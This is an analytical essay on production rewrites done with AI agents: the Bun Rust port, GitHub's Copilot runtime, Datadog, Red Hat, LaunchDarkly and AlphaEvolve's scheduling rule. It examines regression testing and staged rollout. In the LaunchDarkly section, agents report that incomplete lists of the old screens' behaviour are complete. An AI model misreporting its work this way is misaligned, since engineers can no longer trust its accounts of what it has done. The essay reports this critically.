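Before the port could be merged, every test had to pass on six platforms: Linux, macOS and Windows, each on two kinds of processor. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner reports that the team didn't skip or delete any tests, and that he checked by hand that they were running.

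The tests may not have stayed exactly as they were. One of them gave Bun a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and passed only if Bun returned an error, because the Zig version ran out of space at that depth. The Rust version needed less space and read the file, so the test failed. Either the test or the program had to change before the port could pass the gate, although the new behaviour was arguably better.

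The final test run passed on all six platforms, and Sumner merged the port on 14 May. The four runs before it had failures on all six. Some of those failures may have come from faults the agents then corrected, and others from flaky tests. A single clean run is weak evidence against intermittent faults. The agents had been working towards these same tests for days, and Sumner describes no hidden tests that could have served as an independent check.

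### Nineteen regressions

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one, and the team had fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. This is one of them, simplified:

```
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Both lines add a file to the records that Bun's development server uses for hot reloading, which updates a web page as soon as a programmer edits its code. They also check the result. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call inside it always runs. Rust removes the whole `debug_assert!` line, including the call, from release builds, the optimised versions that users normally get. As a result, hot reloading failed in release builds for some projects that use React, a library for building web pages, but still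 worked in debug builds.

A regression gate could have caught this fault only by testing that kind of hot reloading on a release build, since the same test would have passed on a debug build. It would have been simpler to search the new code for every `debug_assert!` containing a call that changes state, and a line in the porting guide could have prevented the fault. Early users could also have found it from the error message, but only if they had the affected kind of React project. Automatic fallback would not have helped, because the missing call raised no error and the failure appeared only later, when a page tried to reload.

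The second regression began as a placeholder. Bun stores long filenames in a list that spills into overflow blocks when it fills up. In the Zig version, each block had room for 2,048 names. The agent that ported this code wrote 64 instead, with a comment saying that the number was a stand-in until a later phase. This cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects reached it. Both limits fit a list of 8,192 names followed by 4,095 overflow blocks:

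8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752

8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

The agents had also copied an old bug from the Zig code that affected the end of the list, and the lower limit exposed it. When a project reached the end of the list, the Rust version stopped with an error. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end without warning, because the team had compiled it without the check that catches this.

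Developers are unlikely to write a test with 270,273 long filenames unless they already suspect a limit. A much simpler check could have let the gate block the merge, because the code still contained a comment describing a value as temporary. Running the old and new versions on a few of the largest public projects would probably have exposed the fault too. A small random canary might well have missed it, since few users have projects of that size.

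Differential fuzzing would have had a good chance of finding a third regression. The Rust version crashed when it read a certain kind of text file with an odd number of bytes, whereas the Zig version had ignored the last byte. The Bun team started continuous fuzzing of the code that reads file formats only after the merge. After 100 billion runs, this fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

Other problems appeared almost immediately. *Rust port lands fixes across server, HTTP, and build* (2026), a digest of changes to Bun on the day of the merge, reports that a developer had to restore the Zig version's setting for detecting dead network connections. Without it, a request could hang. Two days later, according to *Security hardening and resolver cleanup* (2026), the team fixed 36 security issues, but the digest does not separate faults that the port introduced from those it copied from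 the Zig version.

Sumner weighs the 19 regressions against 128 bugs in version 1.3.14 that the new version fixed. One of these bugs leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used Bun to bundle its code. After 2,000 bundles, the old version was using 6,745 MB and the new one 609 MB. Rust helped because it runs cleanup code automatically. The team had earlier tried the same fix in Zig but abandoned it because it was hard to trust.

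The 19 regressions cannot simply be subtracted from the 128 fixes to measure the net improvement. The fixes range from crashes to help text in the wrong colour, and include repairs the team made after the merge, some of which could also have been made in Zig. The regressions are only those noticed within eight weeks, before any numbered release. There was one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, which could mean that the port introduced very few regressions or that people had not yet found the rest.

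### From merge to release

After the port was merged, it went first to Bun's canary channel, which gives unfinished versions to anyone who asks for them. Sumner writes that on 14 May he was confident enough to commit to Rust but not to release it. Canary users are volunteers, not a random sample, so their results can't be compared with everyone else's as in a canary that a company runs on its own servers. They can still test the problems they care about. The database company Prisma, for example, had suffered from memory leaks and from connections that did not recover after a pause. It tested the Rust version, found both problems fixed and launched a public test service on it.

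Claude Code began using the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed this by finding an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy. Sumner reports that median start-up time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Because Bun is bundled with Claude Code, users received the Rust version without choosing to, nine weeks before Anthropic offered it as a finished release.

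This trial covers millions of machines, but they all run the same program, Claude Code, which starts commands, reads files and contacts a server. It has little need to hot-reload a React page or load 270,000 filenames, so it could run for months without triggering either of the regressions above. The lack of complaints is good evidence that the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses work, but very little evidence that the other parts do.

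Bun 1.4, the first numbered version in Rust, came out on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026). That was 14 weeks after the merge, about nine times as long as the port had taken. The team used the time to add features as well as to find faults. It also repeatedly missed its own release dates. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists the promised dates, the earliest being 7 July.

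### The critics

Kelley asked why anyone should trust the old test suite. Sumner's account, published a day earlier, gives part of the answer. The port also had to pass a second gate, the Rust compiler, which enforces strict rules on memory use, the area where the old suite had done worst, without anyone having to think of a test. But the compiler doesn't check whether a program still behaves as it did before. All 19 regressions passed both the compiler and the tests, so Kelley was right to question the suite's ability to catch changes in behaviour.

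Kelley also objects to Sumner's choice between strict coding rules and a safer language. Kelley thinks that projects get rid of bugs mainly by putting in engineering time, and that Bun had not done this. Sumner says the team was already fuzzing the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says the Bun team told the Zig developers it was not fuzzing anything. Neither offers records, and they may be describing different periods.

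The argument about memory safety depends on how much of the new code the compiler checks. In July, Bun had about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, covering some 27,000 of its 780,000 lines, or about 4%. Piirainen, a Bun user since 2022, thinks this suggests that the port did not deliver the safety that was its purpose. Sumner replies that 78% of these uses are a single line, typically a call into a C or C++ library that Bun will keep using, and that the number of uses will fall as the team cleans up the code.

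The percentage understates the risk, because a mistake in one unsafe line can damage memory that the safe code relies on. But reviewers can search for the word `unsafe`, whereas in Zig they had to suspect every line. The old kind of fault does not seem to have gone away entirely. *Bun v1.4.2* (Dylan, 2026) reports that after a rare failure on Linux, Bun closed the same file twice, which could close an unrelated file.

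Piirainen also worries about who will maintain the ported code. In the month before the release, an automated account made 15,800 changes to Bun and Sumner made 790, and more than 5,000 proposed changes were waiting. The conditions for repeating the port are also demanding. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely, who met Sumner in July, lists a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well the port will work.

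### Since August

Reports since the release are hard to use as evidence about the port, because version 1.4 changed so much else. The release notes list over 2,900 fixed issues and two rewritten networking components. They report that Claude Code's median processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, but attribute this to changes in how Bun handles memory rather than to Rust. If the count of fixes starts from version 1.3.0, about half of them came before the port, since Bun lists 1,432 in the 14 Zig versions after 1.3.0.

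Version 1.4.1 followed on 4 September with 202 more fixes, according to Jarred's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), and introduced two regressions. One made Bun give two variables the same name when it bundled a program. The bundled program usually failed to start, but sometimes it ran and calculated wrong values. Dylan's version 1.4.2 fixed both regressions the next day. A fault like this comes from ordinary development and would have been just as possible in Zig.

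Some breakages were deliberate, though to a user they look the same as mistakes in the port. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a developer's migration diary in Japanese, lists four things that stopped working after moving from 1.3.14 to 1.4.4, including configuration files that the old version had read leniently. The writer fixed all four with small edits and refers readers to Bun's published list of breaking changes.

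The hosting company Trigger.dev found a more serious problem. *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (Allam, 2026) announces the company's move to Bun 1.4.4 but warns of an unsolved regression in the client for HTTP/2, a protocol that some Google Cloud tools rely on. Bun marks this area as rewritten for 1.4, so the regression may have nothing to do with the move to Rust. Trigger.dev's customers can choose between the old and new Bun with one line of configuration, which is in effect the flag that Bun lacks. Allam advises affected customers to stay on the old version, but Trigger.dev will refuse new deployments on it from 5 January 2027. Until they switch, those customers also go without the fixes in 1.4.4 for Bun's October security advisories.

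Bun's team has since tested another port more strictly. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) introduces a port of Microsoft's TypeScript checker, a tool that finds mistakes in programs before they run. The port passes all 51,210 of the original's conformance tests, but Sumner writes that for something so complex these "aren't enough". The team therefore took 72 popular projects, deliberately misconfigured them and ran both checkers on each. Every error had to match in file, line, column and code. The team could have made this kind of comparison in May, when it had a working Zig version to run beside the Rust one.

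## Systems replaced piece by piece while in service

Several companies set up their replacements so that old and new code could run inside the same program, which the Bun team could not do. These companies either changed one component at a time or ran two complete versions side by side.

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub's project is the largest of these. The Copilot runtime manages an AI agent's sessions and tools and sends the agent's requests to models. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) lists the Copilot command-line tool, VS Code and Visual Studio among the products that use it. GitHub's engineers had written the runtime in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checks, so it needed Node.js to run. According to Engineer's Codex, they wanted to drop Node.js so that programs in six languages could load the runtime directly.

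Toub led the port of the runtime to Rust, which took about 14.5 weeks. Agents wrote most of the more than 800,000 lines of new code. The code went into the shared codebase through 128 pull requests, one component at a time, while other engineers kept adding features and GitHub shipped 135 releases. Because each component exists in only one language at a time, a team that works this way doesn't have to add each feature to two complete versions of the program.

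There were about nine pull requests and nine releases a week, so an average release contained roughly one newly ported component. If a fault first appears in a release, engineers have few changes to check, and they can revert one component without giving up the rest of the port. The components were still large, averaging more than 6,000 lines of Rust each.

Partway through such a port, TypeScript and Rust have to call each other. InfoQ reports that GitHub used N-API, an interface that lets Node load compiled code into its own process. Engineers compile a Rust component into a library file, and the TypeScript code imports it and calls its functions almost as if they were TypeScript. On every call, the bridge between the two languages converts the arguments into Rust values and converts the result back. Rust can also call TypeScript functions, which a new component needs to do when it depends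 on one that hasn't been ported yet.

Faults can easily arise where two languages meet. Suppose an old function cuts messages to a length of 100. JavaScript's `length` counts 16-bit units and Rust's `len` counts bytes, which gives the same result for plain English text. But the letter é has length 1 in JavaScript and 2 in Rust, so a literal translation would cut French messages too early. If the cut fell in the middle of an é, the Rust code could stop with an error, yet every test that used plain English text would still pass. Numbers can also change, because an ordinary JavaScript number can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³. If Rust sends the customer ID 9,007,199,254,740,993 across the bridge as an ordinary number, its last digit changes to 2.

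The bridge also puts both languages in one process. TypeScript can catch an ordinary error that the Rust code returns, but a memory fault in native code ends the whole process, including any TypeScript fallback. Each call across the bridge also takes time, so if one component calls another thousands of times per request, putting the bridge between them can make the half-ported program slower than the original. Sumner rejected an incremental port of Bun because of temporary code like this. GitHub no longer needed a bridge between two components once both were in Rust.

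GitHub ran its existing end-to-end tests against the replacement code throughout, according to Downie (2026) in *Making the migration affordable*. An end-to-end test operates the whole program from outside, so the same test works whether a component is written in TypeScript or Rust. This makes end-to-end tests a convenient regression gate for a program that mixes languages, but like Bun's suite, they cover only what somebody thought to test.

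The port had to rely heavily on tests because, as Jovanović points out, nobody read all the new code. Toub estimates that he spent about three weeks of his own time on the port. Even if he had spent all of it reading, at 40 hours a week, he would have needed to read more than 100 lines a minute. Colleagues also reviewed the work, but at 400 lines an hour, a complete reading would take one engineer 2,000 hours, or about a year.

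Toub also split large components among agents. Downie reports that he used 15 child sessions for the component that coordinates sessions, each with its own branch and its own working copy of the files. Separate copies keep agents from undoing each other's work, as Bun's agents did when they shared one copy under Sumner. They don't ensure that the 15 pieces work together, and Zhao and colleagues found that most of the faults in large programs built by agents were in how the pieces interacted.

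In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust runtime was 3 to 6 times faster than the old one when it ran as a separate process, and 6 to 21 times faster when another program loaded it directly. Direct loading was still opt-in in October, a sensible precaution because a crash in the runtime would also crash the customer's program that loaded it.

### Two easier ports

Microsoft moved another live AI product, Copilot Cowork, from Python to Rust. Cowork carries out multi-step office tasks for users. The team made its first commit in January 2026, released the product worldwide about four and a half months later and had moved the runtime to Rust by the start of November. Brekelmans writes that agents could propose changes but could not decide what was allowed to happen, and that the team also tested its automated checks.

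Cowork's Python code was less than a year old when the team replaced it. The code had little time to collect the undocumented repairs that Spolsky warned about, and the people who had directed its writing were still working on it. The migration is therefore better evidence that agents can quickly port code to another language than that they can recover behaviour forgotten over a decade.

The Ladybird web browser is a smaller example, with a stricter comparison of old and new code. Its founder, Andreas Kling, used Claude Code and Codex to port part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust, producing about 25,000 lines in two weeks. The ported part turns a JavaScript program into a tree that represents its structure, then turns the tree into bytecode, the instructions that the engine executes. Kling, quoted in Willison (2026), says he required both versions to produce byte-for-byte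 identical output, and he reports no regressions.

Exact comparison suits this kind of code because the code has no side effects and always gives the same output for the same input. Kling could also take thousands of inputs from test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript. The comparison does not cover programs outside the inputs he used, and a port that matches the old version exactly will copy its bugs. But with exact comparison, nobody has to decide which differences matter, which takes up much of the effort in the larger projects. Kling gave the agents hundreds of small prompts and chose what to port and in what order, so his result does not show what they would have done unsupervised.

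### Datadog: two complete systems

*How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring*, by Wakim, describes a replacement at Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring software. Datadog's Stream Router determines where the company's other services write and read customers' metrics. It does not carry the data itself, but a wrong route can send the data to the wrong place. The router stored its routes as separate entries in a key-value database, and some operations had become too large for a single transaction.

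Engineers first designed a new set of linked tables by hand. The application already accessed its storage through an internal interface, a fixed list of methods that the rest of the program could call in the same way whichever database was in use. The team could therefore write a second version of each method for the new database without changing the rest of the program.

For each method, an engineer created a stub that returned an error and ran the existing end-to-end tests, which failed. Claude or Cursor then received the output of the failed tests, the old method, the new table design and notes on what the old code was for, and revised the new method until the tests passed. Claude had written those notes earlier from the old code, a step Wakim calls one of the most valuable in the project. When given broader requests, the models invented interfaces or wrote code that compiled but behaved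 wrongly.

Datadog then ran two independent copies of Stream Router, one on each database, and both served the same requests. Feature flags determined which copy a client used. Every 30 seconds, a validator service compared the two copies' routing answers and alerted the team if they differed. Datadog ran these comparisons for weeks before switching over. This stage mattered because the models had revised their code until it passed the earlier tests, but they could not have fitted it to these comparisons in advance, since the routing data kept changing.

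The main weakness Wakim found in the generated code was speed, which the tests and the validator did not measure because they checked only whether answers were right. The models wrote database queries that returned correct results but made far more trips to the database than necessary. If a trip takes one millisecond, 10,000 separate lookups take ten seconds, while one combined query might take a few milliseconds. Engineers wrote the faster queries themselves, and the models could then copy the pattern into other methods.

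The project took about three months, from December 2025 to February 2026, and the switch to production caused no incident. Wakim reports that operations estimated at 45 minutes now take about a second. The 45 minutes appears to be an estimate for a design Datadog rejected, which kept the old data layout in a new database, so the ratio of nearly 3,000 does not compare the new system with the one it replaced. Datadog then retired the old database clusters, which cut database costs by 90% but left no old system to switch back to.

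### Red Hat: two versions in one repository

At the software company Red Hat, Riccardo Forina led the replacement of a web application that administrators use to manage roles and permissions. He describes it in *How we rewrote a production UI without stopping it* (2026). The new version, V2, used a different permission system and had to ship without changing anything for customers on the old version, V1. Both versions were in the same repository, and a feature flag in the application's outer shell selected which one to use.

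Forina's team spent the first two months writing tests for the code it was about to replace, because the old tests were few and mostly compared rendered output. The new ones clicked buttons in a real browser and checked what happened. While writing them, the team found undocumented behaviour, including a default group that depended on a particular exchange with the server. The team had more than 130 test files before it began changing production code. By March 2026 it had 959 browser tests and 207 end-to-end tests that simulated eight kinds of user, such as an administrator or a read-only user.

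A CI rule stopped V1 and V2 code from importing each other. Both could use a shared layer, which could not import from either. This kept the two versions from depending on each other, but setting the flag to V1 restored only the old interface and left any fault in the shared layer in place. Forina's team was also changing code that V1 relied on, so V1 in March differed from the program that had been running the previous July.

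Forina initially chose to convert files from JavaScript to TypeScript and reorganise them in the same step. This caused regressions, and he couldn't easily tell which change was responsible. He went back and split the work, first converting each file without changing its behaviour, then reorganising it. The team also made one kind of change at a time in the rest of the migration. In January, for example, it replaced the system for managing the application's data one feature at a time, then removed the old system in a single commit across 216 files.

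The tests caught several faults before release, including a server address that did not support an operation the interface relied on and a fault that froze pages for some users. Other regressions still reached production, mostly in areas with the least test coverage. Some came from features that worked separately but failed together. Forina does not say how many regressions reached production, so his statement that the team caught the vast majority is hard to assess. He also mentions the team's AI tools without saying how much of the new code they wrote, so the case, though good evidence about testing and flags, is only indirect evidence about AI-generated code.

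### LaunchDarkly: agents and a twelve-year-old screen

LaunchDarkly sells feature flags, so it has a commercial reason to say that flags make a rewrite safe. Yet its account, *Exorcism of the Haunted Codebase* (Harbaugh and Davis, 2026), is the least flattering of the group about what agents can do. The company wanted to replace the 66,000 lines of code behind its targeting screens, where customers decide who sees which feature. The code was more than 12 years old, and an earlier team had given up on changing one menu in it.

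Davis and another long-serving engineer had six weeks and a $10,000 budget for model charges. Davis expected to finish in four weeks. He planned an automated system in which agents would build 22 phases with little supervision, but he spent his time improving that system instead of the product. He dropped the approach and went through the phases one at a time, with an engineer steering the agents.

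The agents' biggest failing was that they listed only some of what the old screens did. When Davis asked for everything, an agent would return a list and say it was complete, then find more when he asked it to check again. The plan grew from 22 phases to 34 as the engineers discovered what it had missed. By the end of week six, the team had 36,000 lines of new code, most of them written in less than two weeks. In week eight it had 39,000 and was still finding gaps. The last 3,000 lines took about as long as the bulk of the work, so line count was a poor measure of progress.

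At the time of the talk, everyone at LaunchDarkly but no customers were using the new screens. The flag let the team add unfinished code without exposing customers to it. The model charges came to about $7,000. Davis says code review became the bottleneck.

Giving the new version to staff first is a common form of canary, and here it revealed small inconsistencies. But employees of one company probably use its product in similar ways, so a customer with hundreds of overlapping targeting rules might encounter a fault that no employee does. Also, if the new version saved a targeting rule incorrectly, using the flag to switch back to the old screen would leave the wrong rule in force.

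### The four cases side by side

| | GitHub | Datadog | Red Hat | LaunchDarkly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 800,000 lines of new code | One routing service and its databases | One web application | 66,000 old lines, 39,000 new |
| Time | 14.5 weeks | About 3 months | 9 months | 8 weeks, unfinished |
| Link between old and new | Function calls between two languages | Two complete systems, chosen by flag | Two versions in one repository, chosen by flag | New screens behind a flag |
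| Main check | Existing end-to-end tests | Existing tests, then live comparison | New tests of the old behaviour | Review and use by staff |
| First to get the new code | Users of regular releases; direct loading is opt-in | Clients that the flags select | Customers on V2 | Staff |
| Way back | Revert a component | Change the flag | Change the flag, except for shared code | Change the flag |
| Old code | Replaced one component at a time | Retired after the switch | V1 kept beside V2 | Still serving customers |

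Datadog had the strongest protection while both systems ran, because a fault in the new database could not damage the old one. This required duplicating everything, which is practical for a routing service but would be awkward for a program that users install on their own computers. At GitHub, undoing a change meant editing the code and shipping again, so a user with a broken release had to wait for the next one or go back to an earlier one.

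The companies also differed in when they could delete the old code. Datadog paid for its old database every month, so it had a reason to act quickly. Old code that is only files in a repository costs less to keep, but it still confuses people and agents who read it. *i shipped rust i cant write rust* describes a smaller port in which deletion was part of the plan. Danjou moved a Python command-line tool to Rust one command per pull request, and one pull request in the series deletes the Python code. He can't write Rust, so after that deletion he depended on agents or colleagues to change the program.

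### Did live comparison find faults that the tests had missed?

Datadog's validator is the clearest case here of a comparison on live data, but Wakim gives no example of a disagreement it found. The two systems may have agreed from the start, or the team may have corrected some differences during those weeks and left them out of the article. Either is consistent with the switch having gone without incident. The validator was useful in that project mainly because it gave the team confidence, and nobody outside Datadog can tell how many faults it prevented.

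Even complete agreement would be weaker evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. A validator that runs every 30 seconds makes about 80,000 comparisons in four weeks. If they were independent and all agreed, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of disagreement at about 4 in 100,000. But if nobody changes a route for an hour, the validator may be checking the same answers 120 times. The useful count is the number of different routing situations that arose, and four weeks may not include an operation that engineers perform twice a year.

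Datadog also built the new system to perform operations that were too large for the old one, so the old system produced no results to compare for those operations. This will often happen when a company replaces software to get past one of its limits, and the comparison is then weakest for the work that justified the replacement. Engineers can test large operations by splitting them into smaller ones that the old system can handle, or by checking the result against rules such as "every route refers to a stream that exists".

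Wang and Sengupta's port of Codex CLI is better evidence that running whole programs side by side finds faults that tests miss. Their comparison exposed the badly formatted requests that the unit tests had not caught. They used benchmark tasks rather than live traffic, but a shadow run should reveal the same kind of fault, because the fault lay in the connection to another system rather than in any one function.

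Red Hat's escaped regressions support the same conclusion. It is hard to list in advance which features work separately but go wrong together, and real users combine features constantly. However, a shadow run would be hard to arrange for an interface, because a person can click only one version of a button. A team can record a session on the old version and replay it on the new one, but the replay fails wherever the new screen has intentionally changed. LaunchDarkly instead relied on staff to notice differences. Gene Kim, the talk's host, said Davis knew the rewrite would work when he began to confuse the two versions. This suggests that the new screen looks like the old one, but it is little evidence that the new screen saves the right rule.

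### Who writes these accounts

The companies that carried out these replacements also wrote the accounts of them, and most had something to promote. Wakim's article ends with an invitation to apply for jobs. GitHub used Copilot to port Copilot's runtime, and on X it credited the port to "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović calls this true in a narrow sense, since colleagues built the connections to other languages and reviewed the work. He admits that he simplified the story in the same way in the title of his own video.

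Admissions that don't help a company are more credible than the successes it reports. Harbaugh and Davis had no obvious reason to exaggerate how often agents missed behaviour, and Forina had none to invent regressions. Their accounts agree with each other and with the warning about hidden behaviour from Engineer's Codex. The claims about time saved are weaker because they rely on estimates of how long the work would have taken without agents. Toub estimated a year or two for a team, and Kling estimated several months.

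A larger problem is that companies choose which projects to write about. Let s be the share of replacements that succeed, a the chance that a company publishes a success and b the chance that it publishes a failure. The share of published accounts that describe a success is then

s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Suppose companies publish 20% of their successes and 1% of their failures. Success stories will then make up 95% of published accounts if half of all replacements succeed, and 99% if nine in ten do. A reader who picks five accounts at random has a 78% chance of finding only successes in the first case and 97% in the second, so five successes in a row hardly help the reader tell a method that works half the time from one that works nine times in ten. These publication rates are invented, but the result will be similar whenever companies are much more willing to publish successes than failures.

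Failed rewrites have probably become easier to hide. Netscape's rewrite became a famous warning because millions of people could see that no new browser had appeared. If an agent-written replacement for an internal service fails after three weeks and $7,000, the team can delete the branch and nobody outside will hear of it. Engineer's Codex lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Bun, Discord and GitHub, and none of them are failures.

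The accounts also have no control group. Datadog already had thorough tests, a clean interface and a way to run two copies of the service before the models wrote any code. LaunchDarkly assigned two of its most experienced engineers. Either company might have done as well with different safeguards, or badly with the same safeguards and a weaker team. Replacing a system piece by piece would make a controlled experiment possible. A company with 128 components to port could choose 64 at random for a shadow run, check the rest with the tests alone and compare the number of faults users report in each group.

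None of the four companies in the table abandoned its replacement. They came closest with Forina's combined conversion and Davis's automated system, but both times the engineers changed their method and continued. An earlier team at LaunchDarkly gave up on the menu, which is closer to an ordinary failure. Outsiders know about it because the company tried again and gave a talk.

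## AI-discovered algorithms in production

Datadog could compare its two routing systems because both were supposed to give the same answers, but a newly discovered algorithm, such as the van-packing rule, is supposed to give different ones. If the rule changes 9,000 of 10,000 plans, a plan that leaves a box behind will be one of 9,000 differences. Engineers can still use the comparison to choose cases to inspect, such as a van that was 95% full under the old rule and is 40% full under the new one, but they can't use it to decide whether to block the release.

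Besides checking that each answer is valid and measuring how good the answers are, engineers can run the new algorithm on past data in a simulator and set limits on side effects. How well this works depends mostly on how much a program can establish about a single answer:

| Output | Check on each answer | What only many answers can show |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted list | Order and contents, in one pass | Speed |
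| Choice of machine for a job | The machine has room | Wasted capacity, late jobs |
| Result of an AI kernel | Roughly equal to a slow reference calculation | Speed of the whole model |
| Sales forecast | None until the sales happen | Accuracy |

A program can check a sorted list completely, as in Sha's example, so nobody needs to trust the new algorithm. With a forecast, nobody can tell a bad answer from a good one until the sales figures arrive, and even then one wrong forecast proves little. The company has to judge the algorithm by average results, which can improve while some customers get much worse results.

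### Microsoft's trial runs

Microsoft faced this problem before language models wrote much code. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi and colleagues, 2022) describes QO-Advisor, which works on Microsoft's data-processing system, SCOPE. SCOPE runs hundreds of thousands of jobs a day for Microsoft's products, and its query optimizer decides how to carry out each one, for example how to divide the data among machines. Every plan should return the same data, but a bad plan can take many times as long as a good one.

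The optimizer has 256 rules, and QO-Advisor looks for jobs that would run better with one of them switched on or off. It considers only jobs that recur, and tests each change before using it:

1. A machine-learning model proposes one rule to switch.
2. The optimizer recompiles the job and estimates the new plan's cost. QO-Advisor drops the change if the estimate is worse.
3. A test service runs one job of that type outside production, with the old plan and the new one.
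4. A second model predicts the future saving from the trial. The change goes live only if the predicted saving is at least 10%.

The trial run matters because the optimizer's estimates were poor. Over 40% of jobs with large estimated improvements ran slower. One trial isn't conclusive either. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same jobs ten times unchanged, running time varied by more than 5% for over 90% of them. They switched to total processor and input/output time, which was steadier, and set the 10% threshold to allow for the remaining noise. In a test on later data, 91% of the changes that met the threshold saved processing time.

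On 70 jobs from one day, QO-Advisor cut total processing time by 14.3%, though the worst-affected job used 15% more. Total running time fell by 8.9%, but about a fifth of the jobs took longer, the worst by about 45%. Some of those slowdowns were probably noise. QO-Advisor usually has a recommendation for about 5% of jobs, so if a fifth of those slowed down, about 1% of all SCOPE jobs would get worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that even 1% could generate enough customer complaints to overwhelm the product team.

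Microsoft turned QO-Advisor on by default for its first group of jobs in November 2021. QO-Advisor changed one rule at a time, which made a slowdown easy to trace and reverse, and it could choose only among rules that people had written. The systems that Google and Meta have since put into service write new code, which can go wrong in many more ways.

### Google's scheduling rule

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini language models to rewrite a program repeatedly. An automatic evaluator scores each version, and the models build on the best ones. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that they used it to improve Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Better assignments reduce stranded memory, which is memory left free on a machine that has no processor capacity for another job.

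The new rule gives each available machine a score, and Borg favours the machine with the highest. If c is the processor capacity the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and m is the same ratio for memory, then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. Machine A has 8 cores and 32 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 5 cores and 64 GB free, so c is 0.8, m is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. The job goes to A, which then has exactly enough room for another job of the same size. Running the job on B would have left 48 GB of memory free but only one core to use it.

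AlphaEvolve started from Google's existing rule and scored candidates in a simulator using snapshots of past workloads and capacity. Google then tested the new rule on recent data that the search had not used. This second test is essential because the top score among many candidates is partly due to chance. If a search tries 1,000 rules that are all as good as the old one, and the simulator's measurements have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the best rule will appear to be about 0.65 points better, but that gain will disappear on new data.

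After the test, Google introduced the rule across all its data centres. Measurements there agreed with the simulator, and Google says the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing capacity, which would otherwise be stranded. According to Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025.

The white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, doesn't explain how Google estimated how much computing capacity the old rule would have stranded on the same days. In a before-and-after comparison, a change in the mix of jobs could look like an effect of the new rule. Keeping the old rule in half the data centres for a month would have avoided this. The white paper also doesn't mention a staged rollout, a fallback or any effect on how long jobs wait.

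The rule can do limited damage, because Borg first excludes machines that can't run the job and the rule only ranks the rest. Novikov and colleagues call the resulting decisions "effectively correct by construction". That is true of each placement, but a long series of valid placements can still leave no machine with enough room for a large job.

Google preferred this rule to a neural network trained with deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier for engineers to understand, debug and deploy. The whole function is seven lines long, so engineers can spot problems in it that they couldn't find by reading a neural network's weights. For example, a job requesting no processor capacity would make c zero and cause a division by zero, so the surrounding program has to handle that case.

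### A 1% gain and one late job in 10,000

Suppose a company runs a million jobs a day on 10,000 machines, and a new rule packs the jobs 1% better, freeing 100 machines. The rule fills small gaps, so fewer machines are ever completely empty. Each day 200 jobs need a whole machine, and 100 of them, or one in 10,000 of all jobs, now wait an extra hour and miss their deadlines. All the remaining jobs start a second sooner.

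| Measure | Old rule | New rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines needed | 10,000 | 9,900 | Looks better |
| Average wait | 60.0 s | 59.4 s | Looks better |
| Wait that 99% of jobs stay below | 300 s | 299 s | Looks better |
| Jobs on time | 99.998% | 99.988% | Easy to miss |
| Missed deadlines a day | 20 | 120 | Caught |
| Late jobs among the 200 that need a whole machine | 0 | 100 | Caught |

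The average improves because a million small gains outweigh 100 long delays. The 99% figure does not reflect delays among the slowest 10,000 jobs. The on-time rate falls, but a dashboard that rounds to one decimal place will show 100.0% under both rules. Counting missed deadlines shows the problem on the first day, and counting them by job type also shows the cause.

The simulator could catch the fault before release if the engineers record deadlines in the data and include them in the score, since a single replayed day would contain 100 extra late jobs. But a simulator replays jobs as people submitted them under the old rule. If users respond to delays by reserving more capacity than they need, the real gain will be smaller than the simulated one.

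A one-day canary covering 1% of jobs would include about one of the late jobs. Splitting the jobs at random would also be unfair, because both rules would fill the same machines and the new rule could delay jobs that the old one was placing. The company should give the new rule whole groups of machines and compare them with similar groups on the old rule.

Whether the new rule is worth using depends on how much a late job costs. If a machine costs €20 a day, the rule saves €2,000 a day and breaks even when each late job costs €20. The company gains €1,500 a day if the late jobs are routine backups that cost €5 each, but loses €48,000 a day if they are payroll runs that cost €500 each.

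The company can build this into the search by subtracting a penalty for each late job from a candidate's score. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes how the retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts. Coolblue's score combined accuracy over the first 7 days and the full 28 days with a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low, because those leave the shop without stock. However, a large enough saving can still outweigh the penalty for any number of late jobs. If the deadlines are contractual, it is better to reject every candidate that exceeds a fixed number of late jobs.

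Fallback can also help if it moves a whole-machine job while the job still has time to finish. The company could reserve 20 machines for this, which would reduce the saving from 100 machines to 80.

### AlphaEvolve since the scheduling rule

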